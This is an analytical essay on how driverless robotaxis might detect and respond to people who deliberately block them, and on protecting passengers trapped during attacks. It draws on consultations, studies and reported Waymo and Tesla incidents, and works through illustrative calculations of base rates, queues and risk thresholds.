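Repeated re-entry is stronger evidence of hostility. Suppose a hostile person steps back into the road 60% of the times the car tries to leave. Only 2% of other pedestrians come back a first time, but those who do have a 30% chance of coming back at each later attempt, because whatever brought them back, such as confusion or an injured friend, is probably still there.

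| Evidence | Hostile people | Other people | Share who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Flagged, then returned once | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| Flagged, then returned twice | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Flagged, then returned three times | 21 | 2 | 92% |

A designer who treated each return as independent evidence would use the 2% figure every time and conclude that 99% of people who returned twice were hostile, when the true share would be 85%. Waiting for a second return would also miss more hostile people. The car would identify only about a third of them, and by then it would have lost the time the detector was supposed to save.

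A controller needs memory to count returns, and blockers can still avoid the pattern. They can stay in the road instead of leaving and re-entering, take turns in a group so that each person steps out only once, or move on to another car that has no record of them. If hostile people in the example came back only 10% of the time, the share of hostile people among those who returned once would fall from 74% to 32%. A detector's accuracy therefore has to be measured again once people know what triggers it.

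### Who would the car misjudge?

Some people would be wrongly flagged far more often than others because their ordinary behaviour, or an emergency, makes them look like they are blocking the car on purpose.

Someone helping a casualty may show almost every sign of hostility at once. She stays in the lane, faces the car, waves her arms and steps back in front of it if it starts to move, and she looks more hostile the harder she tries to protect him. The casualty may be on the ground behind her, where the car's sensors can't detect him.

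A blind man may not turn towards the car. In the Leeds study, looking at the vehicle was one sign that a pedestrian would let it go first, so a model based on that study might overestimate how assertive he was. The National Federation of the Blind UK told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that self-driving cars must be able to detect people with white canes who can't see oncoming traffic. Britain's Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee added that streets where people rely on eye contact with drivers had already caused unease. A deaf woman may see the car but not hear its horn or a recorded request to move, and software that treats a lack of response as refusal would wrongly conclude that she was refusing to move.

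Children repeatedly run in and out of the road for fun. This matches the re-entry pattern and may even be deliberate obstruction, but a six-year-old doesn't understand the risk. A drunk man may shout, lean on the bonnet and wander back after leaving. He may well be hostile, but he is also less able than a sober person to get out of the way, so even a correct guess about his motive would be a poor reason to treat him more harshly.

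Police officers and road workers also obstruct the car on purpose, but the car should obey them. An officer who raises a hand and moves across the lane to stay in front of the car is doing what a blocker does. A uniform or high-visibility vest helps to tell them apart, though people can wear these without authority. Trusting the clothing does little harm, because an impostor could stop the car without it.

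Sustrans, a British walking and cycling charity, told the two commissions that automated vehicles must stop for people in the road "in all circumstances", and that existing offences could deal with obstruction. A car that always stopped would not need to tell hostile pedestrians from ordinary ones. Sustrans also opposed making pedestrians carry a smartphone or other device to help cars detect them. The same objection would apply to a badge or beacon that marked someone as harmless, since anyone without one would become a suspect.

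### The police line on Interstate 280

In November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco failed to respond properly to police who were entitled to delay it. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, slowing and holding northbound freeway traffic while others cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the driverless car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane.

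The headline of Woodard (2026), *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, is misleading because the car tried to get past but didn't succeed. Potter dates the incident to Friday, November 6, while Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, puts it early the following week. Barmann asks whether a Waymo can recognise police only when their lights are flashing. Neither account establishes why the car tried to pass.

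The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the department cited this incident and another in which three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Its main reason was the repeated danger to road workers. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 encounters and that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must show, among other things, that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

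Both incidents involved traffic control on a freeway, not a pedestrian blocking a car on a city street, but they show the danger of giving cars a general rule for getting past obstructions. From the car's position, the patrol car that swerved to close the gap behaved much like a pedestrian who sidesteps to stay in front. A rule that helped a robotaxi get past a prankster could also send it through a police line or towards road workers.

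Officers don't have to rely entirely on the car to recognise them. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local officials keep self-driving cars out of an emergency area, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Both measures work best when a car has already stopped or hasn't yet arrived. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 870 metres in 30 seconds, so a phone call is too slow for a traffic break, and the car still has to recognise the officers itself. The officers on Interstate 280 had no contact with Waymo and blocked the car themselves.

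### Recognising the same person again

An operator might try to identify repeat offenders by storing data on their faces and sharing it across its fleet. Camara and Fox suggest that companies could build a model of each person their cars repeatedly encounter in the same area. This might improve predictions, but they warn that it would raise ethical and legal questions. They also cite reports that Shenzhen, China, had tried using face recognition to identify and fine jaywalkers.

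Matching faces against a list has its own base-rate problem. In another invented example, an operator keeps a list of 1,000 known blockers, and its software wrongly matches a stranger to a listed person once in every 100,000 comparisons. Each passer-by is compared with all 1,000 people, so about 1% of strangers would match someone on the list. If the fleet scanned a million people a day, that would be about 10,000 false matches. Even a correct match would not establish why the person is in the road this time, since a man who once jumped in front of a robotaxi may later collapse in front of another.

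Camara and Fox write that European data protection law, the GDPR, requires consent for processing data on individuals. This simplifies the law, which also allows other grounds but restricts the use of faces to identify people especially tightly. Pedestrians can't realistically consent to being recorded by a passing car, and those who refused would have no easy way to stay out of its view. Following someone for a minute by position and clothing, then deleting the record when the car leaves, would be much less intrusive. The car could still count how many times the person returns during one encounter, but it couldn't recognise them the next day.

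Cars could also judge people by age, sex or clothing instead of identifying individuals. Camara and Fox call such predictions "a form of bias or prejudice" that may conflict with equality law. Using a stereotype to predict someone's route may be fairly harmless, as in their example that someone in a suit is more likely to be walking to an office. But using one to predict hostility would mean treating people as suspects because of how they look.

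It would also add little accuracy. If young men were twice as likely as the average person to obstruct a car, 16% of the young men flagged by the detector in the first example would be hostile, instead of 9%. More than four in five of those flagged would still be innocent, and they would have to put up with whatever the car did next.

Principle 9 of Germany's 2017 ethics commission on automated driving prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. It doesn't directly cover whether a car should sound its horn or call the police. But if a car may not use such features even when it can't avoid hurting someone, it is hard to see why it should use them to decide whom to threaten when it could wait instead.

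### Which mistakes are acceptable?

How sure the car needs to be depends on what it will do. Let b be the benefit of a response if the person is a blocker, c the cost if he isn't, and p the probability that he is. The response is worthwhile on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c/(b + c)

Suppose that the right response to a blocker would save five minutes, or 300 seconds. These costs are again invented.

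| Response | Cost of a mistake | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a remote assistant to look | 20 seconds | 6% |
| Report the person to the police automatically | 1 hour | 92% |
| Drive on and seriously injure someone who can't move | 1,000,000 seconds | 99.97% |

The detector's alarm is right 9% of the time, which would be enough to justify asking a remote assistant to look. An automatic police report would need about as much evidence as three returns provide. Driving on would need far more, and the calculation still understates how much because it gives no weight to injuring an actual blocker.

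Looking for another route or telling the passengers about the delay also does little harm if the car has misjudged someone. Asking whether the person needs help may even be most useful when the suspicion is wrong. Spraying water at someone, publishing his picture or moving towards him can humiliate or injure an innocent person, so a car shouldn't do these things because of a guess about his motives.

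## What can the car do without threatening anyone?

If a response is harmless to everyone, the car can use it without knowing why someone is in the way. These responses range from waiting to sending staff, but there is little evidence about how well any of them works on someone who is deliberately blocking the car. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* describes ten cases of griefing from five studies, which took place in three countries over four years and used cars that only looked driverless.

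*Defense Against the Dark Cars* proposes speculative design principles for countering griefing, meant to stimulate discussion and not as tested remedies. It also advises more generally that the cars be designed with griefing in mind. Any delay can be a problem for the developer and its customers, and nobody knows how long the behaviour will take to fade.

### Waiting

Waiting is the safest response for the person in the road, and it gives little satisfaction to someone who wants a reaction. Some blockers soon leave; the stunt in Kyle Vogt's video lasted about ten seconds. But waiting doesn't work if the person stays, and much of the delay falls on the drivers behind.

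Suppose that one car arrives behind the robotaxi every six seconds and none can overtake. After 30 seconds there are five cars in the queue, and after two minutes there are 20, which take up about 150 metres and may block the junction behind. If cars arrive at a rate of r per second and the robotaxi waits T seconds, the drivers behind it have together lost about

rT²/2 seconds

by the time it moves. That is 75 seconds for a 30-second wait and 20 minutes for a two-minute wait. Waiting four times as long costs them 16 times as much, even before counting the time the queue takes to clear. This is a reason to try something else within the first minute or so on a busy street. On an empty street at night, the car can wait much longer at almost no cost to anyone.

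Regulators also object to stationary robotaxis. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, told robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and to make changes by the end of the month, according to News Radio 830 KHVH's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

### Setting off sooner

A car can also set off sooner once the road clears. Waymo has made its cars more assertive in general. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A pedestrian named Schreiber noticed the change at a crossing, where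 a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

Setting off sooner can greatly shorten the car's wait in a crowd, but it does little against a blocker, who steps in front of it again whenever it starts to move.

The risk falls on people who are still crossing or who turn back. Futurism, drawing on the Journal's reporting, listed complaints that Waymos rolled through pedestrian crossings, ran red lights and made illegal U-turns. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. However, Waymo's own data show that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers do.

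People still complain that the cars are too timid. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), a reader described Waymos that froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams. Such anecdotes can't show which fault is more common, but they suggest that a car made more assertive in general can still freeze in particular situations.

### Lights, sounds and speech

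A car can use its movement, lights or sounds to show people what it is about to do. Most of the research is about cars that are about to give way. Dylan Moore's 2019 doctoral thesis, *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*, describes a field study with a car that appeared to have no driver. Every pedestrian crossed in front of it without needing a display, and many didn't notice that it looked driverless. In *Sound Decisions* (2020), Moore, Currano and Sirkin found that adding an engine sound made it clearer to pedestrians that the car would yield.

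Displays can help too, but the design matters. In *Ghost Busting* (2023), researchers at the University of Nottingham sent a car with a hidden driver around a campus and tested several displays on its front, including eyes and a face with short messages. Pedestrians trusted some displays more than others when deciding whether to cross.

All of this helps someone who wants to know if it is safe to walk. A blocker already expects the car to stop, so a clear signal that it is yielding only confirms this. To get him to move, the car has to ask him. Amey, a British infrastructure company, suggested to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a car could announce that it needs to move forward, much as a reversing lorry sounds a warning.

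In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) studied how children treated a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its path to step aside, and went the other way if they didn't. Groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose anyway. Some went on to hit and kick it, and one child called it an idiot eight times.

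Making the machine more lifelike may not help. Of the children the researchers interviewed after they had abused the robot, 74% described it as human-like and only 13% as machine-like. Half believed they had caused it stress or pain. Because the interviews included only children who had misbehaved, we can't tell from them whether a plainer robot would have been abused more. But they give some reason to doubt that eyes on a robotaxi would shame a determined blocker into leaving.

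Speech is probably most useful for people who aren't deliberately blocking the car. A distracted man may walk on when he hears a request to move, and a woman kneeling beside a casualty can answer that she needs an ambulance. The message should also appear as text for people who can't hear it. Spoken messages add a little noise for bystanders.

### Announcing that the car is recording

Robotaxis already have cameras, so telling someone that the car is recording requires almost nothing extra. The law firm Weightmans told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a car with nobody on board in charge should give an audible warning and start recording before it moves through pedestrians.

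Announcing that the car is recording could deter someone who fears being identified. It would have less effect on someone whose face is covered, and it might encourage someone who wants to make a video. An audience doesn't always restrain people either. In San Francisco's Marina District, men climbed onto a Waymo in front of a cheering crowd. Recording is more useful afterwards, when the operator has to work out what happened.

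Camara and Fox mention a harsher version, in which the car shows pictures of antisocial pedestrians on a screen. This would punish the pedestrians, so it isn't a harmless response.

### The horn

A horn alerts someone who hasn't noticed the car. Plocek (2026) notes in *Honking at Waymos* that Waymo programs its robotaxis to honk at each other, though this doesn't show how they treat a person who refuses to move. Camara and Fox suggest using the horn as a small penalty, since human drivers already use it to embarrass people who behave badly.

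A blocker can ignore the car's horn or enjoy setting it off, while people nearby have no way to stop it. In the open, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance from its source doubles. A horn that measures 100 decibels at two metres would still measure about 76 at 32 metres, well above normal conversation. Repeated honking at two in the morning could wake a whole street without getting the blocker to move. One short honk is enough to alert someone, and if the person stays in the way, more honking is unlikely to help.

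### A jet of water

Apollo Vehicle Safety (unrelated to Baidu's Apollo software) suggested to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that a car could spray water ahead of itself or give increasingly strident alerts. The firm said it was making both suggestions "for the sake of provoking debate", and thought they were likely to be less risky or more acceptable than moving towards people. Camara and Fox discuss spraying the blockers themselves, and cite reports that the Chinese province of Hubei has used water on jaywalkers.

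The case for soaking a pedestrian is that a soaking is plainly better than a broken leg. But the car would be doing something unpleasant to a person on purpose. Camara and Fox write that engineers are supposed to make systems safe for the public, and that there is almost no precedent for systems that deliberately harm people. They compare it to the 2014 controversy over Facebook showing some users negative news stories, without their consent, to study the effect on their mood.

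Spraying water also has practical problems. It makes the road slippery where the person is standing and where the car may need to brake, and in winter the water can freeze. The spray may hit a child on the pavement. A raincoat would protect a blocker from it, and in hot weather he might well welcome it.

### Creeping forward and stopping short

A car can move slowly towards someone to show that it is trying to pass, and stop before it touches them. Apollo Vehicle Safety accepted edging forward to encourage people to give way but thought deliberate contact was "unlikely to ever be acceptable". At 2 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to react needs about half a metre to stop on a dry road. To stop a metre away from someone, it therefore has to start reacting a metre and a half away.

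Creeping works best in a crowd that is already moving, where people can adjust their paths and leave a gap. The Freight Transport Association, a British industry group, told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that it accepted edging through people who were moving and could get past the vehicle, but not towards people who were standing still. Its support therefore doesn't cover edging towards a blocker who holds his ground.

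If the car creeps forward, the person blocking it can defeat the tactic by staying put. The car then stops a metre away, with less room to steer around him than before. Creeping also puts pressure on everyone else in the road. John Parkin, a professor who replied to the consultation, objected that it implied vehicles had rights equal to or greater than people's.

Several groups, including the Automobile Association and Cycling UK, wanted the car to hand control to a person on board before it edged through people in its way, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to take over.

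### Discomfort instead of collision risk

Camara and Fox propose replacing the small risk of a collision in Sequential Chicken with the discomfort people feel when a car comes too close. They draw on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from others and the discomfort they feel when someone comes closer than that.

In 1966, the anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones around a person. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres, the personal zone to 1.2 metres and the social zone to 3.6 metres, with the public zone beyond that. The sizes change when people deal with robots, depending on the robot's height, appearance, speed and voice.

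Camara and Fox derived similar zones from the physics of a car approaching someone at a right angle to her path. The crash zone ends at the car's stopping distance. Beyond it lies the trust zone, where only the car can prevent a collision, and then the escape zone, where she can get clear without its help. The escape zone begins at

d = vt + wv/u

where v is the car's speed, t is her reaction time, w is the car's width and u is her walking speed. The car covers vt while she reacts and wv/u while she walks across its width.

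The table assumes that the road is dry, the car is two metres wide, she walks at 1.1 metres per second, and she and the car each take half a second to react.

| Zone | Car at walking pace (1.1 m/s) | Car at 20 mph (8.9 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Up to 0.6 m | Up to 10.3 m |
| Trust | 0.6 to 2.6 m | 10.3 to 20.7 m |
| Escape | Beyond 2.6 m | Beyond 20.7 m |

Camara and Fox match the crash, trust and escape zones to Hall's personal, social and public zones. They report that when the car moves at the same speed as the pedestrian, the model reproduces the size of Hall's social zone, which runs from 1.2 to 3.6 metres, to within 4%. This would explain distances that Hall had only observed. But the match depends on the values used in the formula. With a half-second reaction time, the trust zone runs from 0.6 to 2.6 metres. With a one-second reaction time, it runs from 1.2 to 3.1 metres, and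 the vehicle would have to be 2.5 metres wide, about as wide as a lorry, to extend it to 3.6. The agreement therefore isn't strong evidence that people feel uncomfortable because they are calculating whether they could escape.

Inside the trust zone, the person is safe only if the car brakes, so she is in danger if its sensors, software or brakes fail. A car that used this zone to make her uncomfortable at 20 miles per hour would be driving at someone who couldn't get away. The proposal is defensible only at about walking pace, where a mistake is less likely to cause serious injury.

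Even at that speed, the formula assumes that she reacts and walks away, but a frightened person may freeze or fall over. If her walking speed is halved, the escape zone begins at 4.6 metres instead of 2.6. If she stops moving, u is zero and the distance becomes infinite, so she can't escape from any distance unless the car avoids her. People who are frail, drunk or using a wheelchair are more likely to be unable to escape, and a fall can injure them even if the car never touches them.

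A blocker has good reason not to worry. When the car is stationary, the crash zone and the trust zone both disappear. The car has to move to create discomfort, and at walking pace it crosses the whole trust zone in 1.7 seconds. Someone who has chosen to stand a metre from the bumper has also already let the car into his personal zone, which shows that he can tolerate having it that close.

### Going around or turning back

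If someone still won't move, the car can try to leave another way. Changing lanes works if the person is hurt or confused, because he isn't trying to stop the car, but it usually fails against an alert blocker. Suppose he stands five metres ahead and the car has to move three metres sideways to pass him. Accelerating gently at 1 metre per second squared, the car takes more than three seconds to reach him. He needs about half a second to notice and two seconds to walk across, so he can block the new path before the car gets there.

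Reversing puts more distance between the car and the person blocking it. At 5 miles per hour, the car moves faster than a person walks, though someone running can keep up. But if another car arrives behind it every six seconds, the road behind is soon blocked. The car is therefore best able to reverse in the first few seconds, before it can detect that anyone is blocking it on purpose. Reversing also endangers people behind the car, such as a cyclist who has just pulled up. Turning into a side street, when there is one, is safer and only adds a detour.

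Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes a Tesla Model Y robotaxi that got stuck in Austin in August 2026 without anyone blocking it. The car tried to turn right and drove into a corner that bollards had closed to traffic since at least February 2024. It sat there for several seconds and couldn't reverse out. To escape, it then tried to squeeze between two bollards and hit them.

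The video can't show whether the software misjudged the gap or allowed contact in order to get out. Either would be dangerous with people standing around the car. An escape planner therefore needs the same rule against contact as the ordinary planner, and it needs to keep the car where it is when there is no way out without contact.

The car also has to recognise obstructions that it must not drive around. Waymo lost access to California's freeways after one of its cars tried to pass a police traffic break, and it also recalled its robotaxis in November 2026. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the recall concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand, and that Waymo handled it with a software update.

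Brščić and colleagues programmed the robot in the Japanese mall to move away when abuse was likely. They had found that children abused it mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. Their statistical model estimated the chance of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. If the risk was high, the robot headed for a busier area or a taller person, who was probably an adult and might step in. This reduced the abuse in the real mall.

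This works because the robot leaves instead of trying to win the confrontation. It treats children as a risk because of their height, but the only consequence for a well-behaved child is that the robot goes elsewhere. A car has fewer options because it must stay on the road and can't shelter beside the nearest adult. It could still wait for its next customer outside a staffed hotel rather than in an empty car park, or avoid a street where people have just stopped two other cars.

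### Rerouting the fleet

The operator can apply the same idea to all of its cars by sending the others down a different street once someone has blocked one. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers suggested to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that traffic alerts could steer cars away from large numbers of pedestrians. Weightmans thought that cars connected to their surroundings could avoid demonstrations and football crowds.

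Avoiding a street works well when the operator knows in advance where and when a crowd will gather, but a single blocker can exploit it. If the fleet avoids a street for half an hour after each obstruction, a protester who wants no robotaxis in his neighbourhood can keep them off a street for that long by standing in front of one car for a minute. He can then walk to the next street and do it again.

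The road network also limits rerouting. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) examined the options of attackers and of operators of driverless taxi and delivery fleets, using real couriers' routes in ten cities. In most cases, attackers had the advantage and could cripple a fleet by striking weak points in the road network. The study concluded that most cities would need better infrastructure to defend a fleet. It covered denial of service in general, not people stepping into the road, and a prankster is unlikely to study the road network first. But in a city where two bridges carry most of the traffic, even someone who hasn't planned ahead may block a place that the cars can't avoid.

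Avoiding a street harms people who have done nothing wrong. Its residents can't get a ride from their door, and nearby streets get more traffic. Keeping the cars off only one block, for a short time, would limit both the harm and the blocker's reward.

### Sending someone

A remote assistant can look through the cameras and call for help, but staff who go to the car can speak to the person face to face. They may notice that he is ill, or persuade him to leave because he is now inconveniencing a human being. They can also drive the car away if it has a steering wheel, which the Cybercab does not.

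For a large operator, the expense may be modest. If a fleet had 30 long obstructions a day and each took an employee an hour, including travel, that would be 30 hours of work, or about four full shifts. The delay is a bigger problem. If an employee takes 15 minutes to arrive, many blockers will already have left, and traffic will have been stopped in the meantime. A message that help is coming, like the one The Autopian describes on the screen of a blocked Waymo, doesn't shorten that delay. A patient blocker can also leave when the staff arrive and come back after they have gone. If a blocker is violent, the operator should leave confronting him to the police rather than send its own employees.

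### One blocked car, step by step

The following sequence is illustrative, and its times don't come from any company's procedures. An empty robotaxi is driving down a two-lane, one-way street when a man steps in front of it. The car stops four metres from him, and he stays there, facing it.

**At 5 seconds**, the car is still waiting and doesn't use its horn. A display on its front shows that it has detected him. Most people who were just crossing would have left its lane by now. The car starts to count failed attempts to leave, looks for anyone on the ground behind him and checks whether the other lane is free.

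**At 30 seconds**, about five cars are waiting behind the self-driving car. It asks him, aloud and in text, whether he needs help and whether he can let it pass. A remote assistant looks at the scene. If someone seems to be hurt or confused, the assistant calls for help and the car stays still. Otherwise, the car sounds its horn once, briefly, and, if the other lane is clear, tries once to go around him at walking pace. It keeps well away from him, doesn't creep towards him, and stops if he moves into its path.

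**At 2 minutes**, the queue may have reached 20 cars. The robotaxi stops trying to pass and keeps its hazard lights on. The assistant sends staff and calls the police because the lane is blocked. The operator routes its other cars around this one block for ten minutes, then checks again. If the man walks away, the car waits until the road has stayed clear, then takes a different street.

If an ambulance were behind the car, the assistant would call the police immediately, and the car would use any space it had to pull aside, even if only a few seconds had passed.

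## What should happen when passengers are trapped inside?

If someone blocks an empty robotaxi, waiting for them to leave only causes a delay. With a passenger on board, waiting also gives an attacker more time to break a window or force a door, so stopping to protect the person in the road may endanger the passenger. Passengers in San Francisco have faced this danger several times since 2024.

### Three cases in San Francisco

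In September 2024, a woman who gave her name as Amina V. was riding in a Waymo when a man stood in front of it at a red light on Mission Street, KQED reported. He left and came back with a second man, and they demanded her phone number. She repeatedly told them to get out of the way. This went on for a few minutes, while the car's screen displayed a message saying that help would come shortly. The car still didn't move after the men left, so she pressed the support button. The agents asked if she was all right, and the car set off. She turned down their offer to involve the police.

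According to The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*, an agent told a passenger that staff had seen the situation through the cameras. Waymo gave her a free ride and told KQED that such situations were "exceedingly rare".

The threat was more serious in January 2026, when a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how he crossed in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at the passengers. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes, and the car didn't drive away. Fulop said they felt helpless.

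Sherman Watson's ride on May 9, 2026, was worse. Two men attacked his Waymo while it was stopped at a light at Pierce and Lombard streets, in the Marina District. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI harms, records that the car stayed still after one of them grabbed the bumper. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it. Watson asked remote support, which declined, to move the car. He reported a possible cut from the glass, sought therapy and said he had feared that the men would kill him.

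Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, relays Watson's account from the San Francisco Chronicle. The attack lasted about ten minutes, and Watson had no way to sound the horn from the front passenger seat. Waymo later refused to give him the car's video. Although Watson had feared for his life, the police classified the attack as "malicious mischief", which put it on record as damage to a vehicle. Barmann reports that they couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges over the damage.

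### How large is the risk?

These cases are frightening but rare. In autumn 2024, Waymo was providing about 100,000 rides a week across three cities. Over roughly ten weeks, or about a million rides, the press reported at least four incidents in San Francisco in which strangers blocked, followed, vandalised or tried to enter an occupied Waymo, a rate of one in 250,000 rides. If nine more incidents went unreported for each one reported, the rate would be one in 25,000, or four a week. The rate within San Francisco would be higher, because the million rides include Los Angeles and Phoenix.

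Few of these incidents seem to have led to physical injury. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, written before the Fulop and Watson cases, found no report of a robotaxi passenger being violently assaulted or robbed. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told the outlet that such problems would become more common as fleets grew from hundreds of cars to thousands.

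Passengers also have to consider the risks of an ordinary taxi. The lower rate of serious-injury crashes in Waymo's own data matters more to most riders' safety than the small chance of an attack. But crash statistics don't measure that chance, because they don't count incidents such as a passenger spending ten terrifying minutes in a stationary car.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about its competitors. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal disputed Tesla's claim that its Full Self-Driving software is safer than human drivers (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They objected that Tesla had compared different kinds of crash outcome, and had compared new cars with the entire American fleet. New cars tend to have better safety equipment, so they would do well in such a comparison whoever was driving. The senators added that companies have to report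 little safety data to the federal regulator.

Human drivers can also be a danger. Stephanie, a passenger who spoke to The Washington Post, had chosen Waymo partly to avoid riding with a strange man. Then one night several young men in another car followed her and her sister, honking and shouting. She still felt safe taking a robotaxi by day but was no longer sure about taking one after dark. Another passenger, Madelline, got stuck at 2 a.m. behind two drivers who were fighting. She still preferred Waymo to Uber and Lyft because some of their drivers made her uncomfortable.

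### What remote staff can do

A passenger who asks Waymo for help may need several teams, each with different powers.

| Team | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rider Support | Talk to the passenger, change the destination, contact the police | Cannot choose the car's route |
| Remote assistance | Suggest a path or a lane to the car | Does not steer, and the car can reject the advice |
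| Event Response Team | Deal with crashes and police, and move a stopped car | Can only prompt it to creep forward |
| Roadside Assistance | Go to the car and help in person | Has to travel there |

Remote assistants normally advise a car only after it requests help. According to Hawkins, a transport journalist, Waymo wrote to Senator Markey in February 2026 that its assistants give advice "only when requested" by the automated driving system. This works when the software can't interpret a situation, but it may not request advice when it has correctly detected a man at the bumper. The passenger does need help, but he is talking to Rider Support rather than to the remote assistants.

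Only the Event Response Team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios describes its members as Waymo's most experienced remote agents, who mainly handle crashes, towing and dealings with the police. They can only prompt the car to creep forward, and Waymo said they had never done so outside training. If that was still true in May, support had no tested way to do what Watson asked.

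Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its car would not act on remote guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", and Waymo gave a similar assurance. But Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So if an assistant mistakenly told a car that nobody was in its way, the car might not catch the error.

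Help can also arrive late when many cars need it at once. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said the requests created a backlog and delayed some responses, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology. A passenger under attack during a riot or a blackout could wait in the same queue unless the operator prioritised the call.

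When the company's own staff can't free a car, emergency services may have to. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic during an emergency.

### Why Waymo would not tell the car to leave

Self-driving cars stop when a person is nearby, so Waymo advises passengers to stay inside "unless there's an urgent need to exit", which it says is often the safest choice (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). In February 2024, someone interfered with the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. The couple pressed the support button and talked to staff, and the person walked away a few minutes later.

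Moving the car can seriously injure someone who is touching it. A person holding the bumper may fall under the car, a person trying to lift it may have their feet beside a wheel, and a person on the roof may be thrown off. A car that moves forward can also drag someone it has already hit, as happened in the Cruise accident of 2023. Remote staff see only what the cameras show and may not be able to tell an attacker from a passer-by trying to pull him away.

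But waiting is dangerous too. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 1% chance of seriously injuring the passenger in each minute. Over T minutes the risk is

1 − 0.99ᵀ

or about 10% over ten minutes. If the only thing that matters is the chance of a serious injury to anyone, the car should leave when leaving has less than a 10% chance of causing one. An agent who thinks only about the next minute will compare that chance with 1% instead, and may keep waiting throughout the attack. The right comparison is with the time the attack is likely to last or the police are likely to take.

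Where the attacker stands matters more than the exact figures. Driving forward will probably hit him if he is in front of the car, but the lane ahead may be clear if he is at a side window, as Fulop's attacker was when he punched the glass. A rule that keeps the car still whenever anyone is close prevents it from leaving in both situations, even though it wouldn't have to drive into anyone to leave in the second.

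### What a human driver could do

The Star contrasts Fulop's ride with one in an ordinary taxi, whose driver would have driven away. That is probably right while the man was at the car's windows, but not whenever he was in front of it. Even then, a taxi driver could have honked, shouted, reversed or driven onto the pavement to get around him. Koopman told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are "the captain of the ship", responsible for anything that happens to the vehicle, whereas a computer that can only handle traffic doesn't fill that role.

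The law limits what a driver may do to escape. American and British law generally allow people to use reasonable force to protect themselves or others from an immediate attack. Driving at someone can easily kill them, so a driver usually needs a reasonable fear of death or serious injury to justify it. The rules differ between places, and a jury may judge the driver's decision months later. A driver who runs a red light to get away from an armed man may be able to argue that there was no safe alternative.

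Under these principles, a taxi driver could not have driven into the men who wanted Amina's phone number. They were frightening her and holding up traffic, but nothing in her account suggests they were about to injure her. Watson's driver would have had a much stronger case for doing so once the men were breaking the glass. He would still have had to consider whether he could escape without running anyone over, and whether the men wanted to hurt the passenger or only wreck the car.

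Human drivers also make mistakes under attack. A frightened driver may accelerate into a bystander, get out and start a fight, or run away and leave the passenger behind. But a taxi driver can pull away from someone at the side window without treating that person as an obstacle ahead, and an ADS could at least do the same.

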